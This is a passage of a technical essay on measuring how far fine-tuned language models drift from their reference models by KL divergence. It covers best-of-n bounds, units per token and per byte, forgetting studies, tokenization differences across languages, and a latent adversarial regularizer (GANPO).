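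log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, for n = 16. Researchers had long treated this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that it is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true KL can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 16, the error is below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 50,000. That is plausible for an essay but not for a yes-or-no question.

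Their proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward. Two segmentations of one string break this assumption if the reward depends only on the text, so we should apply the result to strings. Adding the segmentations back doesn't change the KL, because selection depends only on the text and the winning text's tokens are an ordinary sample from the starting model. In the toy example with "ab" and "c", best-of-2 with a reward for "ab" raises its share from 50% to 75%, and 2% of those are still `a|b`. The token-level and string-level KL are both 0.13 nats.

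Averages per token fail this check because they depend on how many tokens the tokenizer produces. If two tokenizers cut the same kind of response into 150 and 300 tokens, the upper limit on the KL divergence for best-of-16 is 1.84 nats with both, but the average per token is 0.012 nats with the first and 0.006 with the second.

A developer can also use the bound to test software that measures KL. Best-of-16 can't make any response more than 16 times as probable, so every log-ratio is at most 2.77 nats. If we fine-tune a copy of the model to imitate best-of-16 and the software reports a KL far above 1.84 nats, either the fine-tuning changed the model in some other way or the measurement is wrong.

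### Predicting what a model forgets

More recently, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the KL measured on a new task predicted how much a model forgot when it learned that task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. KL predicted forgetting under both methods, and reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's other abilities at the same performance on the new task.

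"RL's Razor" measured KL(π_ref || π), which averages over the starting model's responses and is the reverse of the KL in the RLHF penalty. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small network that classified images of digits, and 71% for the language models. Lambert quotes only the 96% figure in the lecture on regularization. The KL used in RLHF explained 93% for the digit classifier. Tokenization can't have affected the comparison much, because the digit classifier has no tokens and the language models all had the same tokenizer.

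*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. It compared Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B after three kinds of training: on correct answers from elsewhere, on the model's own correct answers, and with GRPO. Across three tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

Much of this weakness seems to come from the units. The KL values range from 0.4 to 1,254.7. The largest must be a total, because a per-token average that high would mean typical tokens had become e¹²⁵⁵ times less probable. Nearly all the large values come from an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, where supervised training gave values between about 800 and 1,250. On the other two tasks, no value is above 62, yet forgetting was sometimes just as bad.

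The correlation between KL and forgetting, calculated from the published values for each task separately, is 0.75 for following instructions and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown. Each correlation uses only six points, and much of it comes from the gap between GRPO and the other methods. Still, these results suggest that KL predicts forgetting better within a task than across tasks. If Countdown responses are longer, dividing KL by bytes would bring the tasks closer together.

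In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) report drift as an average per token instead. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and a Mistral model on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Helpfulness nearly collapsed in every model at around 0.3 nats per token, and they conclude that the same limit applies across models and sizes.

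### Which comparisons stand

| Source | KL | Kind of figure | Tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Targets of 6 and 10 nats | Total | One |
| Gao and colleagues | About 10 nats at n = 60,000 | Total | One |
| Aouad and colleagues | Up to 8 nats (n = 8,192) | Total | One |
| *Retaining by Doing* | 0.4 to 1,254.7 | Total | Llama and Qwen |
| Sabbaghi and colleagues | 0.3 nats | Average per token | Qwen and Mistral |

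Ziegler and colleagues' figure of 10 nats is a total for a continuation of about 100 bytes, while the figure of 0.3 nats is per token. The first equals 0.14 bits per byte, and the second equals 0.11 bits per byte if a token covers four bytes, so the two rates are close. The totals are much further apart, because a 200-token response at 0.3 nats per token has a KL of 60 nats.

Sabbaghi and colleagues' comparison of the four Qwen models is valid because the models share a tokenizer. The comparison with Mistral is only approximate. If Qwen's tokens averaged 4 bytes on this text and Mistral's 3.5, the same 0.3 nats per token would be 0.108 bits per byte for Qwen and 0.124 for Mistral. That 14% difference would matter for a claim that one family tolerates slightly more drift than another, but not for a limit that Sabbaghi and colleagues read off a plot.

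The totals in *Retaining by Doing* don't have this problem. The paper compares methods within each model family, so its finding that GRPO moves both Llama and Qwen less than supervised training does still holds.

Drift is harder to compare between families, even in common units, because each KL starts from a different reference model. KL measures how far training moved a model from that reference, so it is a poor guide to the model's final behavior. Suppose two policies both give cheerful answers 80% of the time, but one started from a model that did so 10% of the time and the other from a model that did so 50% of the time. The first has a KL of 1.97 bits and the second 0.28 bits, although readers would find the two equally cheerful.

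We could compare where the two policies ended up by measuring the string-level KL of each from the same third model. But that KL would not measure how far either policy had moved from its own starting point.

### Languages and scripts

Token counts vary even more between languages than between tokenizers. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that translations of the same text can differ in token count by a factor of up to 15. Newer tokenizers have narrowed some of these gaps. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it published token counts for a short greeting in 20 languages. The new tokenizer reduced the Hindi version from 90 tokens to 31, the Chinese one from 34 to 24 and the English one from 27 to 24.

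The differences persist. *TokEval* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating tokenizers on 31 languages in 11 scripts, notes that the disadvantages are greatest for languages with little training data and for non-Latin scripts. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) extends such audits to explanations of programming errors, which mix code and English error names with ordinary prose.

The number of bytes in a text depends on its script, though not on the tokenizer. UTF-8 uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Greek, Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for most Chinese characters and for the Devanagari characters of Hindi. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so its word for water takes four bytes as "voda" and eight as "вода". If a policy doubles the probability of this word, the log-ratio is 1 bit in either alphabet, which is 0.25 bits per byte in Latin and 0.125 in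 Cyrillic. Petrov and colleagues found that even byte-level and character-level models need more than four times as many units for some languages as for others.

Counting characters instead removes this effect of UTF-8, but a Chinese character carries more meaning than a letter of an alphabet. Unicode can also store "é" as one character (two bytes) or as an "e" followed by a separate accent (three bytes), so both the character count and the byte count can vary for the same text. Counting words is no better. *Semantically Cohesive Word Grouping in Indian Languages* (2025) points out that a Chinese word has close to one unit of meaning, while a Malayalam word can combine several.

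The next table applies these measures to one response in three languages, assuming a total drift of 12 bits in each. The English and Hindi versions have 600 characters and the Chinese one has 200. The English and Chinese versions each take about 600 bytes, and the Hindi one takes about 1,500 (its spaces still take one byte each). The token counts follow the proportions in OpenAI's example.

| Drift in bits | English | Hindi | Chinese |
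|---|---|---|---|
| Per response | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Per character | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Per byte | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Per token, older tokenizer | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| Per token, GPT-4o's tokenizer | 0.090 | 0.070 | 0.090 |

With the newer tokenizer, average drift per token varies less between these languages than average drift per byte. So bytes are a good unit for comparing tokenizers on the same text, but not necessarily for comparing languages. If a trainer set the penalty per byte in this example, the policy could drift 2.5 times as far in Hindi as in English and incur the same penalty.

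Total drift per response is the safest measure for comparing languages, as long as the prompts are translations of each other. For example, best-of-16 has the same limit of 2.65 bits in every language, but dividing by bytes would turn it into 0.0044 bits per byte in English and 0.0018 in Hindi. If we still want a rate, we can divide every total by the length of the English version, as Cotterell and colleagues do.

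The total also has a drawback, because a policy that writes longer answers has more opportunities to drift, and the total doesn't distinguish a small change in every sentence from a large change in one. Within one language, the rate per byte helps account for differences in length.

KL per byte should also be calculated by dividing the total KL by the total number of bytes, rather than by averaging each answer's log-ratio per byte. Suppose the policy writes a 10-byte answer and a 100-byte answer half the time each, while the reference model writes the short one 80% of the time and the long one 20% of the time. The KL is 0.32 bits, and dividing it by the average length of 55 bytes gives 0.006 bits per byte. Dividing each log-ratio by its answer's length before averaging gives −0.027 bits per byte, because this gives too much weight to the short answer, whose log-ratio is negative.

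### Paraphrases

A string-level KL does not depend on token boundaries, but it still counts every change of wording. If the reference model says "Hi there" 90% of the time and "Good morning to you" 10% of the time, and the policy reverses these probabilities, the KL is 2.5 bits, though most readers would see no difference in meaning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, use this pair of greetings to argue that penalties on tokens are a crude measure of changes in behaviour.

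The same algebra that separates strings from segmentations applies here. If every string had one definite meaning, then

string-level KL = KL between meanings + average KL between wordings of the same meaning

Some users might also want to remove the last term from the penalty. But although we can use a decoder to determine exactly which token sequences give the same string, no such program can determine which strings have the same meaning. Wording also often matters to readers, for example when a policy becomes ruder while giving the same information.

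Jiang and colleagues also object that "Hi there" and "Hit there" are close as text but different in meaning. This is a weaker argument against KL, which doesn't measure similarity in spelling. The penalty for writing "Hit there" depends on how rarely the reference model writes it, which is presumably very rarely.

GANPO instead compares the internal states of the policy and the reference model. It runs both models on the same stored responses and takes the vectors from each model's last layer. Small networks called discriminators learn to tell the policy's vectors from the reference model's, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. One discriminator handles preferred responses and another handles rejected ones. GANPO adds the resulting term to the DPO or SimPO loss.

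The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| DPO with GANPO | 29.7% | 33.9% |
| SimPO | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| SimPO with GANPO | 36.7% | 50.5% |

The responses were about as long as before, and scores on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning tests changed little. GANPO also degraded less at high sampling temperatures, where the DPO model's accuracy at following exact instructions fell by almost 20%.

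None of the experiments measures drift on paraphrases, so these gains don't show that the method treats paraphrases better. The discriminators also give the policy extra information about preferences, because they learn to separate its vectors for preferred responses from the reference model's vectors for rejected ones. That information could explain the gains. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the discriminators with a simple squared distance between the vectors, the Gemma model scored 27.0%, slightly below plain DPO.

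Shenfeld and colleagues' results on internal states are mixed. In their digit classifier, the distance between activations explained only 52% to 55% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL did. In language models, they measured how a network arranges different texts relative to each other, and similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning but 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

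Internal states also depend on tokenization. A language model produces one vector per token, so splitting the same text into different tokens changes the number of vectors and their values. Different model families also have unrelated internal coordinates, and often vectors of different sizes. GANPO can compare a policy with its own reference model, but it gives no common scale for comparing drift in Llama with drift in Qwen.
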